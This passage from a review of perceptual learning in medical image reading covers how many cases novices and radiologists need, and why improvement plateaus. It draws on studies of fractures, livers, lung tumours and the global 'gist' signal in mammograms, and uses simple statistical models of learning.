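| End | Best five: about 90% correct; average: below the residents | d' 0.74 on new images (third experiment) | d' of 1.35 or more | d' 1.71 on new images |
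| Specialists on the same test | About 90% correct | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The number of trials explains little of the difference between the columns. Students who practised on melanomas for more than 640 trials finished with more than twice the d' of students who practised on lung tumours for 720. The appendicitis study by Johnston and colleagues falls between them, with a d' of 1.18 on new slices after 800 trials. The melanoma students started ahead, and each of their photographs was cropped to a single typical spot. A lung tumour is small and often faint, and it can be almost anywhere in a large picture full of ribs and blood vessels.

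### Why the doses differ

A simple mathematical learner shows how the strength of the signal and the amount of irrelevant detail affect the number of cases needed. Suppose the learner describes every image by k numbers, called features, such as the brightness of one region or the sharpness of one edge. Within each category, each feature varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The average abnormal image differs from the average normal one by a vector δ of k numbers. Its Euclidean length, d, is the highest d' that anyone could reach with these features.

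The learner has to estimate δ from n labelled images of each category. It averages the features within each category, subtracts the normal average from the abnormal one, and uses the difference, w, as its weights. For each new image, it computes the weighted sum of the features, as in the reweighting model, and calls the image abnormal if the sum is high.

The achieved d' follows in four steps.

1. An average of n images has an error with variance 1/n on each feature. The difference between two such averages has an error with variance 2/n. So w = δ + e, where e is a list of k random errors, each with variance 2/n.
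2. For new images, the weighted sum differs between the categories by w·δ on average (each weight times the true difference on that feature, added up). Within a category its standard deviation is the length of w, written |w|. The achieved d' is therefore w·δ/|w|.
3. In the top half of this fraction the errors tend to cancel, because some are positive and some negative. On average, w·δ equals δ·δ, which is d².
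4. In the bottom half they cannot cancel, because |w|² adds up squares. Each of the k features contributes its own 2/n, so on average |w|² equals d² + 2k/n.

Putting the averages into the fraction gives a good approximation when k is not very small:

d' ≈ d²/√(d² + 2k/n)

With unlimited images, 2k/n goes to zero and d' reaches d. Setting d' to 0.9d and solving for n shows that the learner needs n ≈ 8.53 × k/d² images per category to reach 90% of that limit, so halving the signal d quadruples the number of images needed. With 20 features and a strong signal of d = 2, the learner needs about 43 images per category. With a weak signal of d = 0.57, for which even a perfect reader would have an AUC of only 0.66, the learner needs about 525.

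Learners also take longer to show any benefit when the signal is weak. After ten images per category, the learner with the strong signal has a d' of 1.41 out of a possible 2, while the learner with the weak signal has 0.16 out of a possible 0.57. A researcher using a short test would probably record the second result as no learning. This could matter for machine-found concepts, because a difference that specialists have overlooked for decades is more likely to be weak or scattered than strong and obvious.

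Statisticians call the harm done by the 2k/n term noise accumulation. In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan (2008) showed that a classifier that estimates category averages and uses every feature can do as badly as random guessing, even when the categories are perfectly separable. The error in each average may be small, but thousands of these errors add up. *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses the same kind of learner and shows that its errors fall steadily with more examples and rise steadily with more noise in the irrelevant features.

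### How location feedback saves cases

Most features in a medical image are unrelated to the diagnosis. A learner who knew which ones to ignore would lose no signal by dropping them, so k would fall and d would stay the same. Fan and Fan recommend selecting a subset of important features before classifying. A later review, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), also makes the point that a few relevant features can perform much better than all of them. An arrow or an outline does part of this selection for a human learner.

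The table gives the number of images per category that the averaging learner needs to reach 90% of its possible d'.

| Features in use | d = 2 | d = 1 | d = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 426 | 1,705 | 5,249 |
| 20 | 43 | 171 | 525 |
| 5 | 11 | 43 | 131 |

The number of cases needed is proportional to k, so pointing learners to the right tenth of the features cuts the number of images they need by nine-tenths. This makes a long course short when the signal is strong, and may determine whether training is practical at all when the signal is weak. The reduction depends on the signal being in one place. If the information is spread over the whole image, ignoring most of the image also lowers d.

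Hegdé's follow-up experiments provide some evidence that this happens in people. He let 11 new participants look at each mammogram again after answering, with the suspicious region outlined. They reached the standard in 14.9 blocks on average (about 715 trials), about 40% fewer than the 24.7 blocks needed by people who had only the sound. But he did not assign people to the two experiments at random, and the second group had a much sharper screen, which could have helped by itself.

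A third group of four people saw the outline together with a written diagnosis and an explanation of its terms. Hegdé reports that they needed a median of 10.5 blocks, with a range of 9 to 22. For four people, those figures give a mean of 13, so his reported mean of 10.0 cannot be right. With so few people, 13 blocks is no clear improvement on 14.9.

For the averaging learner, a saving of 40% would mean 40% fewer features, but an outline around a lesion excludes far more of the breast than that. The saving is probably no larger because people who get only right/wrong feedback also stop weighing the whole image. Hegdé tracked the eyes of his first group and found that their gaze rarely fell on the lesion before training, but afterwards tended to land there just before they answered. They had learned where to look on their own, so an outline mostly saved them the time that took. An outline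 might save more where the target is harder to find, as with the appendix on a CT slice.

### Practising only on difficult images

The averaging learner also suggests why the group in Chen and colleagues' second experiment did badly. Those students practised on the 62 images that earlier novices had got right 5% to 75% of the time. They did 248 trials, compared with 200 in the first experiment, but scored significantly lower on the final test than the first group had. Chen and colleagues think the difficult images were unrepresentative of the hips in the test.

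In an extreme case, such a selection can teach learners to read a cue backwards. Suppose one visible sign averages +1 in broken hips and −1 in intact ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A trainer keeps only the images on which the sign is misleading, which are the broken hips with a value below 0 and the intact hips with a value above 0. The broken hips in this set average about −0.53 and the intact ones about +0.53, so a learner who compares the two averages will conclude that the sign points to an intact hip. Chen and colleagues' selection was much milder. But the obvious signs point the wrong way in any image that novices get right less than half the time, and the Chen set contained images that only one novice in twenty got right.

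The second experiment also used fewer different images than the first, 62 rather than 200, and this could have caused its worse results instead. But Sha and colleagues found that people who practised on 60 lung X-rays did as well on new ones as people who practised on 120, which makes this explanation less likely.

*The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* (Roads, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work and finds that people who move from easy cases to hard ones usually do better on new images than people who see only hard ones. Some researchers have argued for starting with the hard cases, arguing that this discourages simple rules that will later fail. Roads and colleagues compared the two orders for teaching people to identify melanoma, and their results favoured neither.

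### How people differ from the averaging learner

People differ from the averaging learner most plainly when images repeat. That learner gains nothing from a second look because the image is already in its average, but people do gain. In Chen and colleagues' study, students who saw 320 images twice did as well on the final test as students who saw 640 images once. In Sha and colleagues' study, people who saw 30 pairs 24 times each learned those particular images better than people who saw 60 pairs 12 times each learned theirs, and the two groups did about equally well on new images. Neither study was large enough to rule out a modest advantage for variety. Still, the results are encouraging for anyone short of cases, since repeating a set a few times seems to teach people nearly as much as showing them new cases.

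Imperfect memory would explain this. Suppose each look at an image leaves a blurred copy in memory, with a new random error of variance s² on every feature. If the learner sees n images per category r times each, the term 2k/n becomes 2k(1 + s²/r)/n. With perfect memory, s² is 0, and halving n doubles the term however often the images repeat. If s² is 10, the term is only 9% larger for 320 images seen twice than for 640 seen once, because the blur is the main source of error and a second look reduces it almost as well as a new image would. The value of 10 is only an illustration, as nobody has measured s² in these tasks.

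People also learn less from each image than the formula allows. Johnston and colleagues' radiologists reached a d' of 2.91 on single CT slices, so the slices contain at least that much signal. The students who trained with the arrow saw 80 slices of each kind and reached 1.18 on new ones. For the averaging learner to score that low, k would have to be about 1,700. Either the students were weighing well over a thousand features or, more likely, they took in only a little of each slice. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so the formula can show what makes a task harder but can't predict how many cases a given group will need.

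In other respects people do better than the formula. They start with knowledge of what bodies look like, which is presumably why students could do slightly better than chance on hips before any training. The features they use also change with practice, whereas the averaging learner keeps the same k features throughout. *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity* reports that novices rated the similarity of skin lesions differently after learning to sort them into ten categories.

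Finally, the formula ignores differences between learners. Some of these differences are luck, because people who practise on different images end up with different estimates. For the averaging learner with k = 20, d = 0.57 and ten images per category, the average d' is 0.16, with a spread between learners of about 0.12. But luck in the test cannot explain the lead of Chen and colleagues' best five over the average student. Hegdé's slowest successful learner needed more than three times as many trials as his fastest. The median was about 1,070 trials, so a course of that length would have ended too early for half of the people who eventually succeeded.

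## Where does improvement level off, and why?

Many medical judgements are a matter of degree, such as how much fat an ultrasound shows in a liver, unlike the yes-or-no task of detecting a hip fracture or lung tumour. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) chose the liver task for *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* because even radiologists find it hard. Their novices improved quickly at first, then more slowly after about 200 trials, and finished well short of the experts.

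Each image was a collage of four views of one liver, to be graded from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe). Ninety people with no training in radiology read a brief description of the signs and graded 50 collages as a pretest. They then did four sessions of 100 training trials, seeing the correct grade after every answer, and graded 50 new collages. The whole course took about an hour.

Marris and colleagues scored people by mean error, the average distance between their grade and the correct one. Judging from the differences they report, it fell from about 1.9 grades before training to about 1.2 afterwards, while five experts averaged 0.75. Over the last 20 trials of each of the four training sessions, it averaged 1.36, 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement during training came in the first session and most of the rest in the second. The third and fourth sessions brought no statistically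 reliable gain.

Part of the early gain may have come from noticing that most of the livers were close to normal, rather than from learning to see differences between them. Two-fifths of the livers were grade 2, and only about a quarter were grade 5 or higher. Someone who pressed 2 every time without looking would have a mean error of about 1.4, which is better than the novices managed before training. The novices' final error of 1.2 is lower than 1.4, so they did learn to see some differences, but probably fewer than the fall from 1.9 suggests.

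### How the experts set the standard

Marris and colleagues had no independent measure of liver fat, such as tissue samples. Three consultant radiologists and two less senior colleagues each graded 505 livers, and the researchers used the average grade for each liver as the correct answer. They then dropped the 119 livers on which any expert was more than one grade away from the average.

This makes it hard to score the experts fairly. An expert's own grade is part of the average, so the researchers compared each expert with the mean of the other four. On the livers in the novices' tests, this overstates the experts' skill, because the researchers had kept only livers on which the experts agreed. On all 505 livers, including the disputed ones, it probably understates their skill. The figure of 0.75 comes from this harder comparison, and the novices still fell short of it. They also fell short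 when the researchers merged the seven grades into the four that doctors commonly use.

The gap is therefore real, but it measures how far the novices' grades were from those of these five people. Radiologists who learned from similar teachers may share habits, such as how bright a liver must look to be graded moderate, and averaging their grades would not cancel these out. The average is still steadier than any one person's grades, so a learner trained on it could in principle outscore every individual expert.

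### Pairs, arrows and steps

In a second experiment, 71 new people saw two livers side by side. The program told them the two grades, and they said which liver had which. After two right answers in a row, the program chose a pair with closer grades, and after a mistake, an easier pair. On the final test, mean error had fallen by about 0.33, less than half the 0.69 drop in the first experiment.

Marris and colleagues suggest several reasons. The learners had practised telling livers apart, but the test asked them to grade one liver. They saw only two views of each liver in training, and the pairs did not reflect how common each grade was. The last reason is serious, because the group's final error of about 1.5 was no better than they would have got by always pressing 2. During training, learners quickly reached pairs two grades apart and stayed there in every session. This plateau is weak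 evidence of a limit to learning, because the program made the task easier after every mistake and the hardest pairs were only one step harder.

The researchers then asked the experts what they looked for and used their answers in the training. They randomly assigned 200 people to four versions of a single 90-trial session. Two versions added arrows, circles and short descriptions of three signs: the brightness of the background tissue, the white lines beside the blood vessels, and the darkening of the deeper tissue. Two versions introduced the signs in steps. Learners first decided only whether a liver was normal, then used part of the scale, and finally used all seven grades. One version had both features, and one had neither.

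Neither addition helped, alone or together. The final mean error across the four groups was 1.45. An arrow pointing to the appendix saves a novice from searching the whole slice, but these signs occur in several places and vary by degree, so learners still had to judge how bright an area must be to count as bright. The session was also short, and if 90 trials taught people little beyond the usual range of grades, learners had little skill for the annotations to improve.

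### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against practice. A simple version with a ceiling is

P(n) = C − (C − S) × 2^(−n/h)

Here P(n) is the score after n cases, S is the starting score, C is the ceiling, and h is the number of cases it takes to halve the remaining distance to the ceiling.

Suppose learner A starts at 60% correct, has a ceiling of 84%, and halves the gap to that ceiling every 100 cases. A scores 72% after 100 cases, 78% after 200, 81% after 300 and 82.5% after 400. The last 100 cases add only 1.5 points, while a score based on 50 cases has a standard error of about 5 points at this level. A researcher testing A alone would therefore almost certainly record a plateau, although A is still improving.

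Estimating the ceiling is harder. Learner B also starts at 60% but has a ceiling of 90% and takes 150 cases to get halfway there.

| Cases practised | Learner A (ceiling 84%) | Learner B (ceiling 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| 234 | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| 600 | 83.6% | 88.1% |

The two stay within a point of each other for the first 234 cases, a difference too small for any realistic study to detect. Researchers would need to study much longer practice to see that B can go further.

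The same equation describes an error score, which falls towards its limit. A curve fitted to the end-of-session figures from the first three liver sessions levels off at 1.09, but the fourth figure is lower, at 1.07. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows that a few sessions are not enough to estimate the limit reliably.

The choice of 234 cases comes from a real course in reading children's ankle X-rays. Pusic, Boutis and colleagues (2017), in *A primer on the statistical modelling of learning curves in health professions education*, analysed 20 medical students and 18 residents and fellows who each read 234 X-rays. They received feedback after every case and got credit for a fracture only if they marked its position. Curves fitted to the two groups gave ceilings of 72% for the students and 84% for the doctors, each with a standard error of about 3 points. These ceilings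 are extrapolated from a short stretch of practice, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Individuals varied much more than the smooth group curves suggest. In straight-line fits to each person's scores, practice explained 65% of the variation for one person and none for another. One student got worse by a statistically significant amount, although one such case among 38 learners could be chance.

Some published plateaus come partly from the way researchers draw the graph. Many plot cumulative accuracy, the share of all cases so far that the learner got right. Someone who gets 50% of the first hundred cases right and 80% of the second hundred has a cumulative accuracy of only 65%. The curve also flattens as cases accumulate, because each new case counts for less. In *Describing the learning curve of novices for the diagnosis of paediatric distal forearm fractures*, five nurse practitioners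 performed and read 201 ultrasound scans. Their cumulative accuracy levelled off at 90% after 15 scans each. They got 81% right before that point and 90% after it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. By the fortieth scan, one more answer can move a person's cumulative accuracy by at most 2.5 points, so the flat line is weak evidence that learning had stopped.

In *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a military study, people repeated aircraft-tracking tasks six times. Their sixth scores were not significantly better than their fifth, but the researchers doubted that performance had peaked, so they fitted curves to estimate the ceiling. Few studies estimate a ceiling. In a systematic review of simulation training in the health professions, summarised in ICE Blog's *The Curve Balls with Learning Curves*, only one study reported a theoretical maximum.

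### Trainees and practising doctors

Most learners with some medical training can learn to spot injuries to a high standard within a few hundred cases. *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees* (Starvaggi, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 115 trainee surgeons an online bank of 1,609 children's X-rays, divided into six body regions. The trainees judged whether there was a fracture or dislocation, marked it and rated its urgency, with feedback after every case. They could stop practising on a region once they scored at least 90% overall and on injured and uninjured children separately.

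Trainees reached the standard in 192 of 246 attempts (78%). Reaching it took a median of 141 cases and 35 minutes, but the number of cases ranged from 58 to 909, and a quarter of the successful attempts took more than 313. Trainees caught 78% of injuries in their first 25 cases and 92% in their last 25. The share of uninjured children they correctly cleared rose from 89% to 95%, and d' rose from about 2.0 to about 3.0.

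The final figures are somewhat too high, because trainees could stop when they were doing well. The 54 unsuccessful attempts are almost no evidence of where improvement levels off, because an attempt counted even if the trainee read a single case, and the trainees had only 12 weeks. *Competency Based Learning of Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiographs Using ImageSim*, a poster by Boutis, Lee and colleagues that no journal has reviewed, reports a similar amount of practice for residents, about 120 cases or an hour for each region except the ankle.

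Qualified radiologists also improve when they start on an unfamiliar kind of scan. HealthExec's report *A little training goes a long way in aiding appendicitis diagnosis on MRI* describes a study of nine radiologists and eight residents who had never used MRI to assess sudden abdominal pain. They read 100 examinations of patients with suspected appendicitis and received feedback after each one. The share of appendicitis cases they caught rose from 82% to 92%, and the share of healthy patients they cleared rose from 82% to 88%, though the second rise could be due to chance. These figures imply a rise in d' from about 1.8 to 2.6. Residents did as well as radiologists, though more slowly. One hundred cases were too few to show where either group would level off.

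Speed and accuracy can level off at different points. In the ankle course, the doctors' accuracy leveled off after about 150 cases, but they kept getting faster until the end. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, urology trainees read 200 scans, and more than three-quarters of the total drop in their reading time came within the first 50.

The image itself can also limit how much a reader improves. *Inter-reader agreement in multimodality imaging of carotid plaque-RADS* tracked how closely readers scoring fatty deposits in the neck arteries agreed with an MRI expert, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most readers levelled off after 100 to 150 patients. The ultrasound beginner's agreement rose from 0.29 after 50 patients to 0.50 after 200, then hardly changed. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from information that MRI shows and ultrasound does not, which practice could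 not supply.

Much larger numbers come from hospital work. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center found that 37 radiology residents who graduated between 2015 and 2017 had read an average of 12,709 cases by graduation. In an average of 1.1% of cases, a supervisor's final reading differed from the resident's in a way that could immediately affect the patient. Up to about 16,000 cases, residents who had read more had these disagreements less often and did better on tests. Beyond that, residents who had read more did worse.

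The evidence for this peak is weak. The spread of the counts suggests that only about three of the 37 residents were far enough above 16,000 to show a decline. The researchers fitted a polynomial, and the simplest curved polynomial always reverses direction somewhere, even if the real relationship only levels off. They compared residents with different workloads, so the study doesn't show that any one resident got worse after a certain number of cases. Tiredness or a few hurried readers could produce the pattern. Waite and colleagues describe a study in which residents were less accurate at finding lung nodules on CT after a day of reading, while senior radiologists were unaffected.

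Experience does not eliminate error, even in qualified doctors. Radiologists' error rate on abnormal films has not improved in seven decades, according to Waite and colleagues, who suspect that hospitals have not become better at selecting and teaching trainees in that time. It is unknown whether natural ability limits how good a radiologist can become. In one study they cite, medical students who were better at finding hidden figures in a picture were also better at finding lung nodules, but this link was absent among residents and radiologists. Training seems to have outweighed any initial advantage.

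### Six reasons for a plateau

Unreliable labels limit how high a reader can score. If one label in ten is wrong on a yes-or-no test, a perfect reader scores only 90%. In *Estimating the Irreducible Uncertainty in Visual Diagnosis* (Pusic, Rapkiewicz and colleagues, 2023), 36 pathologists and residents graded 50 slides of prostate tissue on a five-point scale. The slides formed a continuous range of severity, and the doctors drew the lines between grades in different places.

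Wrong labels have a milder effect on learning if the mistakes are random. For the averaging learner of the previous section, mislabeling 10% of the images shrinks the apparent difference between the categories by a fifth but leaves its direction unchanged, so the learner can still reach the same skill with about 1.6 times as many images. Bad labels can't explain why the liver novices fell short of the experts, because the experts were scored against the same kind of label, on a set that included the disputed livers.

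Improvement may also level off because of noise inside the observer. People who see the same image twice may answer differently because their perception, memory or attention has fluctuated. If this noise is as large as the variation between images within a category, d' cannot exceed about 71% of what the images allow. Researchers can measure the noise by showing a set of images twice without feedback, since any disagreement between the two sets of answers must come from the viewer. Marris and colleagues report no such test. Noise that all human eyes and brains share cannot explain why novices do worse than radiologists, but it could help explain why radiologists still make mistakes.

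Improvement may also level off because learners have already mastered the easy cues. Waite and colleagues cite a study of CT scans in which senior radiologists and advanced residents were better than junior residents at finding faint lesions, but all the groups did about equally well on high-contrast ones. The extra years of training had helped only with the hard cases. This fits the results of Sha and colleagues, whose novices were still guessing on the subtlest lung tumours after 720 trials.

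If easy cues run out, the remaining errors should cluster in particular kinds of case. Boutis, Doria and colleagues (2026) report that radiology residents missed 171 high-risk injuries in children, of which 28% were in the elbow, 23% in the pelvis and 16% in the ankle. These shares nearly match the distribution of all high-risk injuries in the case bank, which Starvaggi and colleagues also used. There, 29% were in the elbow, 25% in the pelvis or thigh and 16% in the ankle or foot. The residents therefore missed more high-risk injuries in the elbow largely because they saw more of them there.

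Missing knowledge is the explanation for the plateau that best fits what the liver experts told Marris and colleagues. An expert might first notice that the gain was too high, meaning the machine had amplified the echoes too much, and so judge the other signs differently. The experts could tell this from how the blood vessels looked, because they knew how the machine forms an image and what a normal liver looks like. The reweighting model gives each signal the same weight in every image, but here the right weight for brightness changes from one image to the next, and a short course of labelled examples may not teach people how to adjust it.

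The ankle data also support this, since the doctors had a higher fitted ceiling than the students on an identical course, but the doctors may simply have been further along the same learning curve. Describing three signs to the liver novices did not help, but the descriptions did not cover gain. Nobody would yet know what background to teach for a machine-found concept.

People also lose interest. Participants in the first liver experiment earned £11.05, with an extra £1 for the top quarter. All of them passed attention checks that told them which key to press, but someone who had settled for being roughly right could pass these too.

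Finally, the course may have been too short. The liver novices did 400 trials, about a third of what Hegdé's participants needed on average to learn an easier, two-way distinction. The novices' error fell slightly from the end of each session to the end of the next. Among the trainee surgeons, a quarter of those who eventually succeeded needed more than 313 cases.

### What a longer study could separate

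A course of 1,200 trials would directly test the last explanation, lack of practice. If the liver novices' error on new images kept falling towards 0.75, they had needed more practice. If it stayed near 1.2, lack of practice would be an unlikely cause, but the other five explanations would remain, because under each of them the error would stay flat however long the course.

A longer course would help with the easy cues only if it included enough hard cases and the researchers scored them separately. Average scores can stay flat while people slowly improve on the faint cases, especially when those cases are rare.

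The other four need a change in the experiment as well as more trials. Researchers could repeat some images to measure the noise inside the observer, and use tissue samples in place of the experts' opinions. Paying a random half of the learners more would show whether effort had flagged. To test for missing knowledge, researchers could wait until the curve was flat, then give a random half of the learners a short lesson on gain and how to recognise it. If only that half improved, the plateau was due at least partly to something the learners had not picked up from the images and labels.

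## Can people learn a signal that no one can point to?

Radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram looks wrong before they have found anything wrong in it. This first impression, which researchers call the gist of the image, may come from a faint lesion that the eye happened to land on. It may also come from a global signal, which is information spread over the whole breast with no single spot to mark. A trainer can't point to a global signal or state it as a rule, so it resembles a machine-found concept that comes without an explanation.

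To test first impressions, experimenters show a mammogram for half a second, replace it with a blank outline of the breast, and ask the viewer to rate how abnormal it looked. Half a second is enough time to look at perhaps two places, too few for a search. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, describe an early experiment of this kind. Radiologists reached a d' of about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and about 1 after two seconds, while novices were at chance. When the radiologists saw the image for half a second and then had to mark the abnormality's location, they did no better than random clicks on the outline.

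*Global processing provides malignancy evidence* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021) describes two explanations of the first impression, and both may be true. In the older one, from the radiology researchers Kundel and Nodine, the first glance picks up a disturbance in one place and steers the eyes towards it. In the newer one, the viewer registers the texture of the whole breast, which may differ in women at higher risk of cancer.

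### Healthy breasts and early images

The newer explanation predicts that radiologists should beat chance even when the image contains no lesion. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed 15 radiologists one breast at a time for half a second. Some of the images showed the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one. The radiologists distinguished these from images of women without cancer with a d' of 0.59, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. Because the healthy breasts contained no lesion, a lucky glance at one cannot explain this result.

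Dense breasts carry a higher risk of cancer, and ratings based on density alone would have scored about as well as the radiologists did on the opposite-breast images. But the radiologists' abnormality ratings had almost no correlation with density (−0.02 for these images), so they were probably using something else. They also didn't depend on a mismatch between the left and right breasts. When the two breasts on the screen came from different women, radiologists still reached a d' of 0.66 at spotting the pairs that included a cancer.

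In another experiment, radiologists saw only a small square of tissue, about an eighth of a breast. Their d' was still 0.33 to 0.40 for squares without the lesion, whether the squares came from the breast with cancer or the opposite one. If the eight squares in a breast carried independent information, a viewer who combined them perfectly would have a d' √8 times as high, 0.93 to 1.13. The actual d' for the whole opposite breast was 0.59. Either the squares contain much of the same information or people can't take in the whole breast in half a second.

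Blurring the mammograms cut d' from 1.06 to 0.26, while keeping only the fine detail made no significant difference. The experiment had only nine radiologists, and its abnormal images included visible lesions, so the result may not apply to the opposite breast. However, some of the first impression is measurable. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* found that measurements a computer takes from the whole image can predict how abnormal radiologists will find it at a glance.

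Images from before a cancer became visible are a harder test. In *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) used mammograms taken three years before doctors could see the women's cancers, along with normal mammograms from women who stayed free of disease for at least three years. American radiologists reached a d' of 0.21, British radiologists 0.22, and British radiographers, who are not doctors but read screening mammograms, 0.21. The AUC was about 0.54. These images counted as abnormal because of a later diagnosis, and the opposite-breast images because of a diagnosis in the other breast, not because anyone had seen anything in them.

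In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 breast specialists 200 single-breast mammograms each, 40 normal and 40 of each of four abnormal kinds. The values in the d' column are converted from AUC with the usual formula.

| What made the image count as abnormal | Median AUC | Equivalent d' |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the image | 0.81 | 1.26 |
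| Healthy breast, cancer in the other one | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Earlier image, sign visible in hindsight | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Earlier image, no visible sign | 0.56 | 0.20 |

The figures for the opposite breast and for early images with no visible sign nearly match those of the other two studies. Karla Evans and Jeremy Wolfe worked on all three, so an independent replication would still be valuable. The statistical analyses also mostly test whether other radiologists would beat chance on the same images, so they provide less evidence about other patients. The early images in the 2019 study came from only 35 women. Brennan and colleagues checked whether a few unusual images explained the result, and it held when they dropped the two images with the highest ratings.

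Readers also don't always detect the signal. When Evans and colleagues mixed early images with visible cancers, the readers as a group no longer detected the early ones reliably, although the six most experienced did. Brennan's specialists detected them in a similar mixture. More viewing time may not help. Raat, Farr and colleagues (*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, 2021) found no consistent difference between radiologists' results after half a second and with unlimited time.

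Radiologists probably learned to see this signal, since novices usually can't and readers in the 2019 study who had read more mammograms in the past year did better. How they learned is less clear, because they rarely find out which normal images came from women who later developed cancer. They may learn it from visible cancers, since the tissue around a lesion carries some of the same signal.

### A glance at a tissue slide

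Novices can learn to classify some medical images at a glance within an hour. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023), DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues gave 20 undergraduates one of Kellman's adaptive modules, in which the students sorted slides of skin tissue into normal tissue and four types of disease. The module took 45 minutes on average, and the students saw about 315 images, including repeats. Afterward, they classified 42% of new slides correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

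The students then saw 288 slides, half of them diseased, for half a second each. A scrambled picture followed each slide to cut short any further processing. The students said whether the slide was normal or abnormal, and whether they knew this or were guessing. If they said "abnormal", they also chose one of the four diseases. Their d' for telling normal from abnormal slides was 1.06 overall. It was 1.03 on new slides and 1.10 on slides from the training, so they were not simply remembering images. When they correctly called a slide abnormal, they chose the right disease 35% of the time, against 25% by chance.

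The students said they were guessing on 45% of slides, and their d' on those was still 0.68, compared with 1.44 when they said they knew. DiGirolamo and colleagues take this as evidence of two signals, one that people are aware of and one that they are not, but a single signal would produce much the same pattern. If each student had one signal with a d' of 1.06 and said "guess" for the 45% of slides closest to their cut-off, their d' would be about 0.44 on guesses and 1.66 on the rest. The actual figures are closer together, as they would be if people judged their own certainty imperfectly. The students may therefore have said "guess" when they were just unsure.

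DiGirolamo and colleagues also considered how quickly students learned the normal category. Students who had needed fewer normal slides to master it did better on the slides they said they knew, and this accounted for 44% of the variation between students. There was no such link for guesses. They conclude that people detect disease partly by comparing a slide with a mental template of normal tissue, and suggest teaching normal images first. The data support this advice only weakly, because students who learned normal tissue quickly may simply have been better at the whole task. Testing the advice would require randomly assigning some people to see normal slides first.

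The study also provides little evidence about global signals in the strict sense, because every diseased slide contained visible disease, which the module had highlighted after each answer. There was no half-second test before training, so training may not account for all of the d' of 1.06.

### Training people on images with nothing to find

Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans tried to teach the global signal in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (2023). Nineteen people with no medical training enrolled and four withdrew. The other 15 did nine online sessions of 720 mammograms each, about 6,470 views in nine hours.

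In each trial, the novice saw one breast, rated it from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal) and was told only whether the rating was right or wrong. The lack of location feedback may matter less here than it did for the appendix, because if every part of the breast carries some of the signal, novices see some of it wherever they look. The program allowed up to 2.5 seconds per image at first and shortened this for people who did well enough. Of the training images, 40% were normal, 15% showed an obvious cancer and 15% a subtle one. The remaining 30% had no visible lesion and showed either the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other breast or a breast one to six years before a cancer became visible.

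The novices took the same test before training, immediately after it, and seven to ten days later. It consisted of 200 mammograms, each shown for half a second without feedback. Sixty were abnormal images with no visible lesion.

| | Before | After | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| AUC | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| Bias (below 0 = readier to say "abnormal") | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
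| People above chance on a stricter test | 5 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

The changes in d' were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). That test compared all three averages, and the third was back at the starting level, so the test was not very sensitive to an immediate gain. Twelve of the 15 people had a higher d' after training than before. If training had no effect, 12 or more would improve only about 2% of the time. Familiarity with the test images can't explain the rise, because d' fell back the third time people saw them.

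The AUC is less encouraging. A rise in d' from 0.27 to 0.38 should lift the AUC from about 0.58 to 0.61, but the AUC rose by only 0.007 and went up for only nine people. Raat and colleagues prefer d' because they had told everyone to treat 50 as the dividing line between normal and abnormal. But people became much readier to say "abnormal", and a d' calculated from one cut-off is unaffected by such a shift only if the bell curves for normal and abnormal images are equally wide. Some of the gain in d' may therefore be a change in bias, and the gain is small for nine hours of practice.

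### Learners and non-learners

Raat and colleagues then divided the novices into nine learners, whose d' tended to rise over the nine training sessions, and six non-learners, whose d' tended to fall. On the test, the learners' d' rose by 0.21 (p = 0.009), but most of the gain was gone a week later. On images with no visible lesion, their d' after training was 0.57, close to the radiologists' 0.59 on opposite breasts.

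This result is weaker than it looks. Raat and colleagues did not preregister their analysis plan, and they sorted people after the fact by whether they had improved. Even if nobody had learned anything, about half of the 15 people would have shown a rising trend by chance, which is only slightly fewer than the nine who did.

To check whether the sorting could have created the result, Raat and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 15 people who rated images at random, then sorted the simulated people in the same way. The simulated learners' d' rose by only 0.001 between the first test and the second, so the sorting alone does not produce a gain when ratings are random.

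The simulation also left out people's good and bad days. The first test was on the same day as the first training session, and the second was on the same day as the last. Someone who was tired on the first day and alert on the ninth would improve in both training and tests, and so count as a learner. Their test score could then fall back a week later, even though they had learned and forgotten nothing. Raat and colleagues instead see this drop as a sign of perceptual learning, arguing that people would have remembered a simple rule.

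The two groups also differed before training. The learners were already above chance on the images with no visible lesion, and Raat and colleagues suggest that these people were already more sensitive to the texture of the images. But across all the images, the non-learners did better at the start. On the stricter test, four of the six non-learners were above chance before training, compared with one of the nine learners. Going by the published averages, the non-learners' d' was about 0.35 before training and 0.30 afterwards, while the learners' d' rose from about 0.22 to 0.43. Some of the learners' improvement could be catching up after a poor start.

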